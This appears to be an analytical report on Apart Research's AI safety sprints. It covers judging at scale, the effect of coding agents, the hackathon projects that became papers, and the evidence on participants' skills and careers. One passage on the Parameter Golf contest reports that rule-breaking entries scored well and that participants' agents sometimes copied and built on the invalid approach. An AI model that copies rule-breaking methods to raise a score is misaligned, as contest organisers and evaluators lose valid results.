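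The defence is stronger if the judging exists mainly to select people. Apart Research describes its programmes as a funnel with "a wide entry and a narrow exit", in which most participants leave after the sprint and a few get much more support. For that purpose, a judge needs to know which teams ask good questions and work well, and a wrong result does not necessarily count against them. Nanda's comments fit this purpose, since he tells each team what to do next and urges several to continue. But the prize list is a poor guide to which findings to trust.

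### From 25 entries to 234

By October 2026, Apart Research reported a total of more than 1,700 sprint projects, up from 485 reports in late 2025. Reading each of the over 1,200 new reports once, at 20 to 30 minutes apiece, would take roughly 400 to 600 hours.

The two totals may not be fully comparable. Over the same period, participants rose from more than 5,000 to more than 8,700, or three new participants per new project, compared with ten earlier. Such a sudden change suggests that Apart has changed how it counts either participants or projects. But individual events have clearly grown, from 25 entries at the November 2022 interpretability hackathon to 216 and 234 at the sprints of June and September 2026.

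Reviewing has had to change as the number of entries has grown. In 2022 each entry had nearly nine reviews from participants, and the same two experts could compare all 25 entries. If each judge reads eight reports, 234 entries need about 30 judges to be read once and 60 to be read twice. The April sprint had at least 40 judges. If the September sprint had 40, each report would have been read 1.4 times on average. With so few readings, one judge's mistake can decide whether a team places well. The newer system improves on 2022 in that the reviewers are not competing for the prizes and every team is supposed to get written feedback.

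Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision, are used at sprints, but it is uncertain whether they explain the growth. The Bogotá site spent $329 on AI tools, including Claude Code and Codex. AI Safety México held its practice hackathon with support from Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor.

The sign-up figures suggest that most of the increase in entries came from more people signing up. At the November 2022 rate, the 971 people who signed up in September 2026 would have produced about 165 entries. Help from agents is one possible explanation for the remaining 69, but Apart's first hackathon had the same ratio of entries to sign-ups as the September 2026 sprint, before anybody had a capable coding agent. Agents may still have attracted people who would not otherwise have signed up, and they may have made each report longer or more ambitious, which a count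 of entries would not measure.

Parameter Golf better shows how agents affect a contest when nearly everyone uses them. Participants had to build the best language model they could in a file of at most 16 megabytes, with ten minutes of training on eight graphics processors. Over eight weeks, OpenAI received more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 people, and the vast majority mentioned using agents. Agents helped beginners get started faster and made it easier to try speculative ideas that people might otherwise have skipped. But many entries were small variations on the leading entry at the time. When a submission got an unusually good score by breaking the rules, other people's agents sometimes copied the invalid approach and built on it.

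On some days hundreds of submissions arrived, too many for the staff to inspect by hand. OpenAI built a triage bot on Codex, its own coding agent, to flag entries for human review, and some participants made tools to help others check that they were following the rules. A sprint organiser could similarly have an agent try to run each team's notebook before judging starts and report which numbers it failed to reproduce. The judges could then spend their half hour on questions like Nanda's, about whether the comparison was fair and whether the conclusion follows. This would only work if teams had to submit their code.

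Agents probably make the reports harder to judge in other ways. A clear, well-formatted paper used to be a modest sign of care, but it now takes little effort to produce, so a high presentation score is weaker evidence of a team's care. An agent can also run fifty variations of an experiment in a weekend, where a person might manage ten. If each variation has a 5% chance of a lucky result, the probability of at least one rises from 40% to 92%. A team could instead have the agent run the missing baselines or test a finding on a thousand prompts.

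Other institutions have similar difficulties. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026) describes AI conferences flooded with AI-generated papers and academic reviewers who increasingly use AI to evaluate them. Disclosure is one common response. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, requires authors to explain their use of AI in a section that does not count towards the page limit, under its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*. The research organisation ARC also considers openness about the use of language models when it awards prizes in a current contest. AIcrowd's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* give entrants an extra week to finish the write-up but do not let them submit or regrade any work during it, a rule that would suit sprints. A sprint could combine disclosure with extra time by having each team use the added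 days to list the experiments it ran before the one it reports, including those an agent ran for it.

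## From weekend report to published paper

Most participants stop working on their projects after the weekend. The few teams that continue have to repeat their experiments on far more data, add the comparisons they had no time for, and write a paper for peer review.

### The route after the weekend

After a sprint, Apart Research picks the people behind the most promising entries for its Studio, where they spend four to six weeks turning their idea into a research proposal. Those with the best proposals join the Fellowship, which lasts four to six months and should end with a paper submitted to a conference. Apart gave these durations in late 2025. A few months earlier, it had listed four weeks for the Studio and three to six months for the Fellowship, so the schedule is probably flexible.

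Fellows work remotely and part-time, so they can keep their jobs. Apart gives them a mentor, a project manager and computing time from sponsors. Some teams publish earlier, and in recent rounds many Studio proposals appeared directly as workshop papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, and their reviewers usually accept shorter, less finished work.

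In 2023 Apart had only the Fellowship, so it had to decide straight after a sprint which teams to support for months. It added the Studio in late 2024 to make the process more efficient. By November 2025 it had supported 45 people in the Studio and 105 in the Fellowship, about one fellow for every 48 sprint participants. Apart now lists only Sprints and Fellowships as its programmes, so the Studio may have ended or become part of the Fellowship.

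Apart estimated the cost at about $1,000 for each Studio participant and $5,000 for each fellow. In spring 2025 it told donors that $100,000 would pay for four peer-reviewed papers, or $25,000 each. This fits its record, since 105 fellows had produced 22 papers, or nearly five fellows per paper. A sprint entry costs roughly $170 to $245, so a paper costs at least a hundred times as much.

### The Louvre in Rome

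The best-documented case of a weekend report becoming a published paper is the November 2022 project on model editing. Language models memorise facts during training, and some are wrong or go out of date. Retraining a model is expensive, so researchers have developed ways to edit a single fact by changing a small part of the weights. One of these methods, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes a single MLP layer. For example, it can edit the layer so that its response to "Louvre" makes the model predict "Rome" instead of "Paris" as the museum's location.

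Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and Jochem Hölscher first tested whether editing a fact in a model also changes its answers about the obvious consequences, and found that it did not. After they edited in the claim that Michelle Obama is married to Trump, the model did not name her when completing a sentence about Trump's wife. After the Louvre edit, it did not place the museum in Italy.

They then looked for side effects and found that mentioning the Louvre could make the edited model say "Rome" in an unrelated sentence. For example, it completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome". The team called such edits "loud facts".

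The form of the edit probably helps to explain this. ROME adds a matrix to the layer's weights that depends on only two lists of numbers, *u* and *v*. For an input *x*, the layer's output changes by:

change = *u* × (*v* · *x*)

The push therefore always has the same direction, *u*, and only its strength depends on the input. For example, if *u* is (0, 3) and *v* is (1, 0), the input (2, 5) gets a push of (0, 6) and the input (0, 5) gets none. ROME chooses *v* so that the push is strong at the word "Louvre" and weak at most other words. But attention heads can carry the effect from "Louvre" to later words, including those in the sentence about Obama.

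ROME's developers had tested for side effects, but their test missed this one. By Sunday the team had a few striking examples and had proposed a stricter test, which they expected to expose the problem but had not yet run at scale. Neel Nanda called the project a clever minimal example of a gap in the existing metrics and encouraged the team to write it up.

### A stricter test

*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, by Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, appeared in May 2023, six months after the hackathon. They state in the acknowledgements that they ran the first versions of the experiments there.

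They started from CounterFact, a benchmark of 21,919 false statements compiled by ROME's developers. A researcher edits one statement into the model, then asks about other subjects that shared the original answer. For example, one edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. When the model is then given the prompt "The native language of Montesquieu is", the answer should still be French. The model passes if it gives "French" a higher probability than "English", and its neighbourhood score is the share of such prompts it passes.

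None of these prompts mentions Darrieux, so they cannot detect side effects that appear only when the edit's subject is mentioned. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues put the edited statement in front of every prompt, so the statement that Darrieux's mother tongue is English now comes before the question about Montesquieu. They named this version CounterFact+.

The neighbourhood score also compares only two words. After the Louvre edit, mentioning the museum made "Vatican" more likely too, which the score ignores. The researchers therefore added a metric that covers every possible next token, the neighbourhood KL divergence (NKL). If *P*(*w*) is the probability of token *w* before the edit and *Q*(*w*) its probability afterwards, then:

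NKL = Σ *P*(*w*) × log(*P*(*w*) ÷ *Q*(*w*))

Suppose the model can give only three answers about Montesquieu, and the edit lowers the probability of French from 0.6 to 0.3, raises Latin from 0.3 to 0.6 and leaves English at 0.1. French is still more probable than English, so the model passes the old test. The NKL is 0.6 × log 2 + 0.3 × log 0.5, or about 0.21, compared with 0 if nothing had changed.

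The table shows the neighbourhood scores for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, spreads the change over several layers. Constrained fine-tuning, the simple baseline, trains one layer a little further on the new fact and limits how far its weights can move.

| GPT-J | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% | 20 |
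| Constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% | 25 |
| ROME | 79% | 33% | 46 |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% | 42 |

The unedited model's score also fell, by 20 points, possibly because language models tend to repeat words that have just appeared in the text. The edit itself therefore accounts for roughly 26 of the 46 points lost with ROME, and only about 5 of the 25 lost with fine-tuning. The results for two smaller models were similar. In GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion weights, the score after a ROME edit fell from 76% to 14%.

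The new test also reversed the ranking. MEMIT scored best of the three methods on CounterFact, but fine-tuning scored best on CounterFact+. The researchers did not recommend fine-tuning, because it does worse on other measures, such as whether the model gives the new answer when someone rephrases the question.

NKL gave the same picture. Between the two benchmarks it rose about fivefold for ROME and elevenfold for MEMIT, but only 1.6-fold for fine-tuning.

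The weekend project had shown with a few examples that loud facts exist. For the paper, the researchers mainly had to find out how common they were, which they measured on three models, with 99% confidence intervals. They left out the results about logical consequences. Kran, Ioannis Konstas and Fazl Barez joined the two main authors, and Hölscher moved from the author list to the acknowledgements. The paper lists among its limitations that the researchers found the failures by inspecting cases by hand and tested only one edit at a time.

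### What later work made of it

The paper does not seem to have changed how most researchers test edits. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (January 2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues still described the two-answer comparison as one of the two main tests for side effects, and found it too insensitive.

They made 2,000 edits at once to a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. MEMIT has a setting that controls how strongly it protects the model's other knowledge, and they varied it by a factor of 10,000. The score on the two-answer test fell only from 89.7% with the strongest protection to 87.1% with the weakest. But the share of unrelated prompts on which the model kept its original top choice for the next token fell from 95% to 74%. KL divergence, another measure of the damage, rose from 0.015 to 0.552.

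The old tests were also unreliable for comparing methods. Liu and colleagues ranked ten editing methods on two datasets and measured how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement averaged 0.10 for the old tests and was 0.75 for KL divergence. They also proposed measuring the overlap between the most likely next tokens before and after the edit, which is easier to interpret.

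Liu and colleagues do not cite the 2023 paper and appear to have reached the same objection independently. Their agreement is good evidence that the objection is sound, while the missing citation suggests that the paper had limited influence on the field. The two tests are complementary, since Liu and colleagues did not put the edited statement before their prompts to look for loud facts, and the 2023 paper did not test many edits at once.

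Their KL values are not comparable with the earlier ones, which were around 0.00002 for edited models on CounterFact+. KL divergence summed over all tokens should be far larger when so many answers change, so Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues probably averaged over the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. This would not affect their comparison between methods.

### From two case studies to 18,432 neurons

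Alex Foote's winning entry from the same weekend, the program for finding what activates a neuron, led to two papers. He had tried it in two case studies at the hackathon. Nanda objected to how it changed later words, but said he would like to discuss developing the idea into a more robust tool.

By April 2023 he was a co-author. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *N2G*, delete everything after the word on which the neuron is most active, which fixes the flaw Nanda had pointed out. The program then works in four steps:

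- Starting from that word alone, it adds the preceding words one at a time until the neuron reaches at least half of its original activity.
- It masks each remaining word in turn to measure how much the neuron depends on it. If masking a word reduces the activity from 2.0 to 0.5, the word's importance is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 2.0, or 0.75.
- It asks BERT, another language model, for likely substitutes for the important words, and checks which ones keep the neuron active.
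- It merges the results into a graph of the words that activate the neuron and the context they need.

One neuron, for example, responds to the label "category: reptiles" if "idae", the ending of family names such as Gekkonidae, has appeared earlier in the text.

The graph was the main advance over the weekend report because its predictions can be tested. The researchers took the 20 texts that activate a neuron most strongly, built the graph from ten of them and used it to predict where the neuron would be active in the other ten. They did this for 50 randomly chosen neurons in each layer of a six-layer model.

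A month later, in *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) processed all 18,432 neurons of the model, which took about 48 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly nine seconds per neuron. They also added two baselines. The simpler one is a table of the words on which the neuron was active in the first ten texts, without context. The stricter one also requires the five preceding tokens to match.

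The table gives the average F1 scores. F1 combines precision, the share of predicted activations that are real, with recall, the share of real activations that the method predicts. A perfect score is 1.

| Layer | Neuron graph | Single words | Words with exact context |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Third | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Last | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The graphs describe early neurons fairly well and late ones poorly, though still better than either baseline. Late neurons tend to respond to more abstract ideas, which many different words can express, so a graph of exact words cannot capture them. The test also favoured the graphs, because it used only texts that activate the neuron strongly and a model designed to make neurons easier to interpret.

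The researchers could also search the collection of graphs, which would not have been possible with two case studies. They found a neuron that responds to almost any repeated sequence of words, and 60 pairs of neurons whose graphs were nearly the same.

The May paper's acknowledgements do not mention the hackathon, but the paper is almost certainly connected to the weekend report. Both have the same lead author, shorten texts and use substitutions from BERT.

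### Which other papers began at a sprint?

Four other pieces of work by people in or around the Alignment Jams may have developed from entries, and the connection differs in each case.

Clement Neo and Joseph Miller had found the "an" neuron but had not worked out what activates it. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) followed up that work in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, which cites it and introduces the term "next-token neurons" for neurons of this kind. They selected the 40 best examples in each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large and collected 20 texts that strongly activate each neuron. To find which attention heads were responsible, they took the dot product of each head's output and the neuron's input weights.

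Some heads activated a neuron only in certain contexts. For the neuron that predicts "number", one head was active in phrases such as "debuted at number one" and another in phrases such as "mobile number". The team had GPT-4 write an explanation of each head, then predict from the explanation alone whether the head would be active in ten new texts. The score is the average of the share of "active" predictions that were correct and the share of "inactive" predictions that were correct. The explanations averaged 0.575, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from random guessing, though a few heads had a clear role. The paper addresses the question that the January entry left open, with new experiments.

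Michelle Lo moved further from her January 2023 entry, in which she had looked for neurons that respond to words with similar meanings. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tested whether a concept returns after its neurons are removed. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to mark names in text. They then removed the half of its neurons that responded most distinctively to place names, and its F1 score fell from 0.94 to 0.03. After they retrained the model on the data twice, the score returned to 0.92. Neurons in earlier layers now responded to the concept, often ones that had already responded to something similar.

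If this holds generally, removing a dangerous concept from a model may not be permanent. But the retraining taught the model to mark names again, so some recovery was to be expected. A control experiment also raises doubt about the method for choosing neurons. In DistilGPT2, another small model, removing randomly chosen neurons halved the score from 0.44 to 0.22, a bigger fall than removing the same number of place-name neurons caused. If the place-name neurons were the most important for the task, removing them should have caused the bigger fall. The paper shares one technique with Lo's entry, comparing the meanings of the words that most activate a neuron, but it did not develop from her weekend result.

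For Michael Lan's paper, the evidence is an unsigned note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a shared online table of Nanda's research ideas where people can record their progress. One of the problems is how a model continues a sequence such as "1 2 3 4", and somebody wrote beside it that they had done "rushed and crude" work on this at a hackathon in July. They reported finding that head 9.1 (head 1 in layer 9) outputs the next member of the sequence, and they hoped to polish the work.

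In November 2023 Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, reported the same head in the same role in GPT-2 Small. The note is therefore probably by one of them, and the hackathon was probably the July 2023 Alignment Jam. If so, the work had grown considerably in four months. The researchers tested numerals, number words and months with 1,536 prompts each, and found that the three tasks share part of a circuit:

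- Head 4.4 detects neighbouring members of a sequence.
- Head 7.11 passes this information to the last word of the prompt.
- Head 9.1 attends mainly to the most recent member.
- The MLP in layer 9 does most of the work of producing the next one.

Removing head 9.1 from the circuit reduced performance by 35% on numerals, 28% on number words and 43% on months. The team found a similar circuit in Llama 2, a much larger model with 7 billion weights. They cite the model-editing paper as a reason to look for shared circuits, since an edit meant for one task could damage another task that uses the same parts.

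The fourth case is *Robustness of Model-Graded Evaluations and Automated Interpretability*, a post by Lermen and Kvapil on how far one can trust a language model to grade or explain another. It appeared on 15 July 2023, and LessWrong lists it among the posts that came from the hackathons.

Barez, a researcher at Apart and Oxford who had helped run the November 2022 hackathon, co-wrote the model-editing paper, both of Foote's papers, and those by Neo, Lo and Lan. His involvement in all six suggests that having a senior researcher available afterwards mattered a great deal, perhaps as much as the weekend itself.

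### The eight winners

The table shows what followed from the winning entries of November 2022 and January 2023.

| Weekend | Team | Subject | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| November | Foote | What activates a neuron | Two papers (2023) |
| November | Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson, Hölscher | Side effects of model editing | Paper (2023) |
| November | Sato, Mukobi, Govil | Backup heads | None found; report and code online |
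| November | Sarid and five others | Concepts in Connect Four | None found; report and code online |
| January | Miller, Neo | The "an" neuron | Post (2023); related paper by Neo (2024) |
| January | Mathwin, Corlouer | Pronoun circuit | None found; report and code online |
| January | Lo | Automatic neuron descriptions | None on this question; paper on another (2024) |
| January | Sarid and eight others | Soft prompts | None found; report and code online |

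Two of the eight winning entries became papers and a third became a widely read post. With so few winners, the long-run rate of publication could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 65%. Some of the other teams may have continued without publishing, or published under a title that is hard to link to their entry.

A subject can attract new people after the original team has left it. In the shared table of open problems, someone signed up for the pronoun problem in May 2023, four months after Mathwin and Corlouer's weekend. In July, another person took up the question of whether backup heads follow a general pattern.

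A post is a common step between a report and a paper. Besides the one by Lermen and Kvapil, LessWrong's list includes the post on the "an" neuron, Heimersheim's short coding guide, the two puzzle solutions and Edoardo Pona's *Superposition and Dropout* (2023). A post takes days rather than months, and readers can question the authors directly, as they did about the "an" neuron.

### Papers per entry

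Apart's own totals give a rough ratio of papers to entries:

| Date of count | Sprint entries | Papers | Papers per 100 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 485 | 22, peer-reviewed | 4.5 |
| October 2026 | more than 1,700 | more than 60 "publications" | about 3.5 |

The share of entries that become papers could be higher or lower than 4.5%. Foote's one entry led to two papers, and Lo's paper, which did not start from her entry, counts towards the total if Apart includes all of its fellows' work. Papers that former participants write elsewhere may be missing, since Apart mentions at least two NeurIPS papers by alumni separately. The totals also cover every subject on which Apart has held a sprint, so they are weak evidence about interpretability in particular.

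The figure of 22 was probably also out of date, since Apart had given the same number in spring 2025. Apart later reported five more acceptances, one at the main NeurIPS conference and four at NeurIPS workshops. Including them would raise the ratio to 5.6%.

The apparent decline by October 2026 is no more reliable. Apart no longer describes the papers as peer-reviewed, and it now has a research division whose papers may be included in the total. The way entries are counted may also have changed. Papers also appear months after entries, which lowers the ratio whenever sprints are growing. The June and September 2026 sprints produced 450 entries, few of which could have become papers by October. Excluding those entries, the ratio would be about 4.8%.

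At least two of the 40 entries from the two early interpretability weekends became papers. That 5% is close to Apart's overall ratio, but with so few papers the match could easily be a coincidence.

An acceptance rate at a conference or workshop is a different measure, because it counts only work that people considered ready to submit. In 2026, a natural place for a sprint team to submit was the interpretability workshop at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe it as the third of its kind and say over 600 people attended the previous one, but they give no acceptance rate. Even a strict workshop would probably accept far more than 5% of its submissions, since the weakest projects are never submitted.

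### How long ordinary hackathon projects last

Few hackathon projects survive for long. Nolte, Chounta and Herbsleb (2020), in *What Happens to All These Hackathon Projects?*, followed 592 software projects from 73 hackathons held in spring 2018, most of them for students. They counted a project as active if somebody had saved a change to its online code. After the event, 35% of the projects had at least one such change. The share was 17% by the sixth day and 3.6% after five months. Among 11,889 projects from American student hackathons in 2018 and 2019, 7% had any activity after six months.

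More than half of the teams that Nolte and colleagues studied had written that they planned to continue, but their plans made little difference to these numbers.

By comparison, two papers from 40 interpretability entries is a respectable result, because a paper takes months of work and a saved code change may only fix a typo. The two measures are only loosely comparable, however. A software team may stop because its prototype has served its purpose, and a research team may keep writing without changing its code.

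Nolte and colleagues also looked for what distinguishes the projects that continue. In the first six days, winning was strongly associated with continuing, especially when prizes were scarce. They gave each winning team a weight:

weight = 1 − prizes ÷ teams

Their model multiplies the odds of continuing (the chance of continuing divided by the chance of stopping) by *e* to the power of 1.86 times the weight. At the November 2022 hackathon, where four of 25 entries won, the weight would have been 0.84, and a winner's odds would have been nearly five times those of a similar team without a prize. The prize itself may not cause the difference, since a strong team is more likely both to win and to continue.

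After the first week, winning no longer predicted which projects would survive. Those that lasted tended to have plans to reach more users and teams with varied skills that suited the project. Projects with very intense work in the first few days were less likely to last. For Apart, the most useful finding is probably how quickly teams stop. If an invitation to a follow-on programme arrives two weeks after the sprint, many of the people who receive it will have already stopped working on their projects.

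Imam Mahmoud, Dey and colleagues (2022), in *One-off events?*, traced the code from 22,183 hackathon projects and found that about a third of the code teams wrote during the events later appeared as exact copies in other projects, most of them small. The original programmers were often unaware of the copying and had little intention of continuing their own project. Code was more likely to spread if the team had included an open-source licence. A sprint team can add a licence in a minute before the deadline, and a later team could then build on its notebook even if nobody writes the paper.

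## Whether sprints built skill and led to careers

Few sprint entries become papers, so the case for sprints depends largely on how they benefit participants. Supporters claim that a weekend sprint teaches research skills, makes people more likely to work in the field, and leads to jobs. These claims are separate, since a student can learn a lot and never return to the subject, and an experienced engineer can meet an employer at a sprint without learning much.

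### What a weekend exercises

Philip Quirke had spent his career in software and was new to AI when he entered an interpretability hackathon in 2023, probably the July event that Goldstein also entered. In his report, *Towards Interpretability of 5 digit addition* (Quirke, 2023), he took up a question that Nanda and colleagues had left open after training a one-layer transformer to add two five-digit numbers. The model's errors on each digit of the answer dropped suddenly, but at a different point in training for each digit, and the order in which the digits improved varied between training runs.

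Quirke suggested that the model learns a few small skills for each column of digits:

- Add the two digits and ignore any carry.
- Notice when they add up to 10 or more, which forces a carry into the next column.
- Notice when they add up to exactly 9, because a carry from the right will then pass through to the left.

In 156 + 247, for example, the 6 and 7 force a carry, the 5 and 4 pass it on, and the hundreds digit becomes 4 instead of 3. Quirke estimated that plain addition would get the right digit 50% of the time in most columns, that using the forced carries would add 45 percentage points, and that handling columns that add up to 9 would add the last 5. These estimates are about right, since 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 10 or more, 10 add up to 9, and about half of those nines have a carry to pass on. If the model learns these skills at different times, its errors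 should fall in steps.

He ran no experiments because, he said, he lacked time and knew little about neural network analysis and TransformerLens. By Sunday he had a testable idea and a list of tests. One was to give the model sums in which only the third column carries, set the most active neurons to zero and check whether the carry disappears. He had practised choosing a question, forming a hypothesis and writing it up. Miller and Neo, who spent their weekend on the "an" neuron, practised running experiments as well.

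Other parts of research hardly fit into a weekend. Reading the literature takes days, and some of the mistakes Nanda found in the winning entries came from not knowing how specialists use a term or a method. Few teams attempt a replication. Teams get practice in dropping ideas, since one that fails on Saturday has taken only a morning. But giving up a project after three months is much harder, and teams feel pressure to submit something positive by the deadline even if the idea didn't work.

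Quirke did much of the missing work afterwards. In October 2023, Quirke and Barez reported in *Understanding Addition In Transformers* that a one-layer transformer splits addition into parallel streams, one for each digit, and uses different algorithms for different positions. They also explained why the model does badly on a rare kind of sum, and tested their findings. The weekend report's idea of separate work on each column is recognisable in the paper, which was later published at ICLR (Quirke and Barez, 2024). But Quirke's own report rules out the weekend as the time he learned to run interpretability experiments, so he probably learned in the months after the hackathon.

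### What beginners took away

*A Weekend on Neural Network Interpretability* (Baum, 2023) describes a two-day interpretability course that the French group EffiSciences ran in Paris in May 2023. Participants worked through prepared notebooks and submitted no entries, so it was not a sprint. On Saturday, Auguste Baum implemented GradCAM, a method that highlights the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. On Sunday morning, he implemented the logit lens on GPT-2.

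Baum wrote that his brain was "fried" by Saturday afternoon, when the vocabulary of attention seemed esoteric to him, and again on Sunday afternoon, when the group went through more papers than he could follow. He seems to have learned most from the methods he coded himself, though he left with a reasonable doubt about whether one of them, the logit lens, was believable. Sprint participants get perhaps ninety minutes of this teaching before they have to choose a question, so a complete beginner may well learn more from a course.

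The Bogotá site of the June 2026 sprint is the best-documented case of beginners finishing a project. The sprint covered AI safety in general, including topics far from interpretability, such as drone attacks by armed groups. One of the site's four recognised projects came close to interpretability. It was a study of why "refusal directions", the directions in a model's activity linked to turning down requests, weaken when the model works as an agent.

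Gelves (2026), in *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, reports that 25 of the 33 attendees submitted an entry and that most had never done AI safety research. Of the 13 who answered a pre-event survey, two had published in the field and nine had at most taken a course or read about it. So newcomers can finish a research report in a weekend, and some can write a good one.

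But these participants were not typical newcomers. Applicants far outnumbered the roughly 40 places, and Gelves accepted around 60 because he expected some to drop out. He asked every applicant which problem they wanted to work on and how they would start, and he gave priority to people who had already engaged with AI safety. He recommends the question to other organisers because he found it predicts the quality of entries better than credentials. However, he could only compare the people he accepted, and there were too few entries to treat this as more than an impression.

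The Mexican sites of the same sprint took people with less background. *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* (Montalvo, Valdivia and colleagues, 2026) quotes a mentor in Guadalajara who said that by the final presentations the teams could point to where their solutions broke and what they had assumed. This is a research skill, and the mentor's account is better evidence than a satisfaction survey because he watched the teams all weekend, but he had no earlier measurement to compare with. The organisers concluded that prior experience mattered less than they had expected, but the Mexican entries ranked well below Bogotá's, which if anything suggests the opposite.

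Beginners can also waste a weekend on a problem that is too hard for them. After an AI safety "Thinkathon" in Chile, where 40 students produced 13 submissions, the organisers wrote in *Chilean AIS Hackathon Retrospective* that they should have explained better how hard the challenges were.

Chris Mathwin is one encouraging example from the interpretability series. He submitted a replication of a known circuit in November 2022, then won a prize in January 2023 for searching for a new one. He later joined MATS, a selective mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. In a testimonial that Apart Research published, he said he had learned significantly more than he would have by spending the time elsewhere. His progress suggests that he learned by doing, but it could also have come mainly from studying in the two months between the events, and he had a teammate the second time.

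### What participants intended to do

Kran and Nanda's write-up of the November 2022 interpretability hackathon includes a survey answered by 28 of the about 70 people who had submitted an entry. Respondents' average stated chance of working on interpretability rose from 52.5% to 60%.

The other 42 may have reacted differently, since people who enjoyed an event are usually more willing to fill in a form about it. If the weekend did not change their plans, the average rise across all 70 was 3 percentage points instead of 7.5. If it put them off by an average of 5 points, there was no overall rise.

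An average also doesn't show how many people changed their minds. All 28 may have become slightly keener, or three may have gone from 20% to 90% while the rest stayed the same, which would be a very different result for an organiser.

The figures are also self-reported. Kran and Nanda attribute both figures to the survey after the event, so participants may have had to remember how likely they had thought a career in interpretability was on Friday. Someone who has just had an exciting weekend and likes the organisers may remember being less interested beforehand than they were. They may also think such a career more likely on Sunday night than they would a month later, when they have to apply for positions.

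A later follow-up could have addressed much of this. If the 28 answers were accurate forecasts, about 17 of these people would have gone on to work on interpretability, roughly two more than without the weekend. Anyone with their names could have checked a year later, but Apart does not seem to have published such a check.

In a funding application from around the end of 2023, Apart Research reported a similar figure across its sprints, a self-reported shift of 9.15 percentage points towards working on AI safety. It also said that 80% of participants considered the weekend at least twice as valuable as what they would have done otherwise. The application does not include the number of respondents, so these figures aren't necessarily better evidence than the 28 replies from November 2022.

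The Bogotá answers were even more positive. Of the 16 people who replied after the event, 14 said they were now trying to move into AI safety, though Gelves advised readers to treat this result cautiously. Another 17 did not reply, so the share among all attendees could be anywhere from 42% to 94%. Gelves had also favoured people who were already engaged with the subject, so some had probably been trying to enter the field before they arrived.

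Nine of the 16 also said they were continuing their project or starting related work, and five more planned to when they had the resources. These claims are fairly easy to check, but they deserve some caution because Nolte and colleagues found that a hackathon team's stated plan to continue made little difference to whether it continued.

### Thirty placements

By November 2025, Apart Research had counted 30 placements at more than 20 organisations. The table compares this with its count from that spring. Both counts cover all of Apart's subjects.

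| Date of count | Placements | Sprint participants | Fellows | Placements per 1,000 participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 26 | more than 3,500 | 105 | about 7 |
| November 2025 | 30 | more than 5,000 | 105 | about 6 |

The participant totals probably overstate how many people finished a sprint. If teams were as large as in November 2022, the 485 reports submitted by November 2025 had about 1,360 authors, or fewer if some people entered more than once. The rate is about 2% when measured against authors.

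If all 30 placements went to fellows, the rate among the 105 fellows would be far higher, at 29%. Apart does not say how many of the 30 had been fellows, what it counts as a placement or how long the positions lasted. A person who signs up for a weekend probably has around a one in a hundred chance of finding a position, and most of that chance depends on being selected as a fellow for the months that follow.

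The count may also be too low. Apart says it used to collect only limited data on people at local sites, and that organisers in Paris, at Georgia Tech and elsewhere have told it about several more career changes. Finding a job also takes time, so someone who attended their first sprint in autumn 2025 could hardly have found one through it by November.

### Four careers

Apart has named some of its successes, and other sources add some details. The table separates what happened during the weekend from what followed. A dash means there is no public information.

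| Person | Before | Weekend | Months afterwards | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philip Quirke | Software architect and manager | Interpretability, 2023 | Paper with Barez | FAR.AI, Martian |
| Clement Neo | – | Interpretability, January 2023 | Paper with Barez, Oxford internship | Singapore AI Safety Institute, Neo Research |
| Luke Marks | – | – | Fellowship | Research Fellow at Anthropic |
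| Sami Jawhar | Entrepreneur with a physics and robotics background | METR task hackathon, March 2024 | Research project at Apart | METR |

Quirke's story is the most complete. According to Apart Research, he called his time there a "transformation" and later produced five papers and won $90,000 in grants. His profile at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, *Philip Quirke*, adds that he had been a software architect and an Agile coach (someone who trains software teams in a method of planning their work) and had managed up to 30 people. FAR.AI employed him as a research project manager, a job that draws directly on that experience. The hackathon and the research that followed probably redirected an experienced manager into a new field, which is valuable but different from training a researcher from scratch. Apart describes him as a research lead at Martian, while the profile gives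 his title there as research project manager, the same as at FAR.AI.

By spring 2025 Apart Research listed Neo, who had found the "an" neuron with Miller, as a research engineer at Singapore's AI Safety Institute. He had also been a research intern at Oxford and supported Apart's researchers part-time. *TAISP Talk on Mechanistic Interpretability with Clement Neo* (2025), a report from NTU, which hosts the institute, confirms the job. In the talk, he encouraged students to learn by building things and running experiments. By June 2026 he had founded Neo Research and was working on evaluating AI models, according to Apart Research's *HackTalk*. The order of events fits the idea that the weekend started his career, but none of these sources quotes him on what he would have done without it.

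Apart's evidence about Luke Marks covers only the fellowship, not a weekend sprint. He estimated that the fellowship gave him 1.5 to 2 years of career progress he would not have made otherwise. His position at Anthropic may be a place on the Anthropic Fellows programme, which is itself a form of training.

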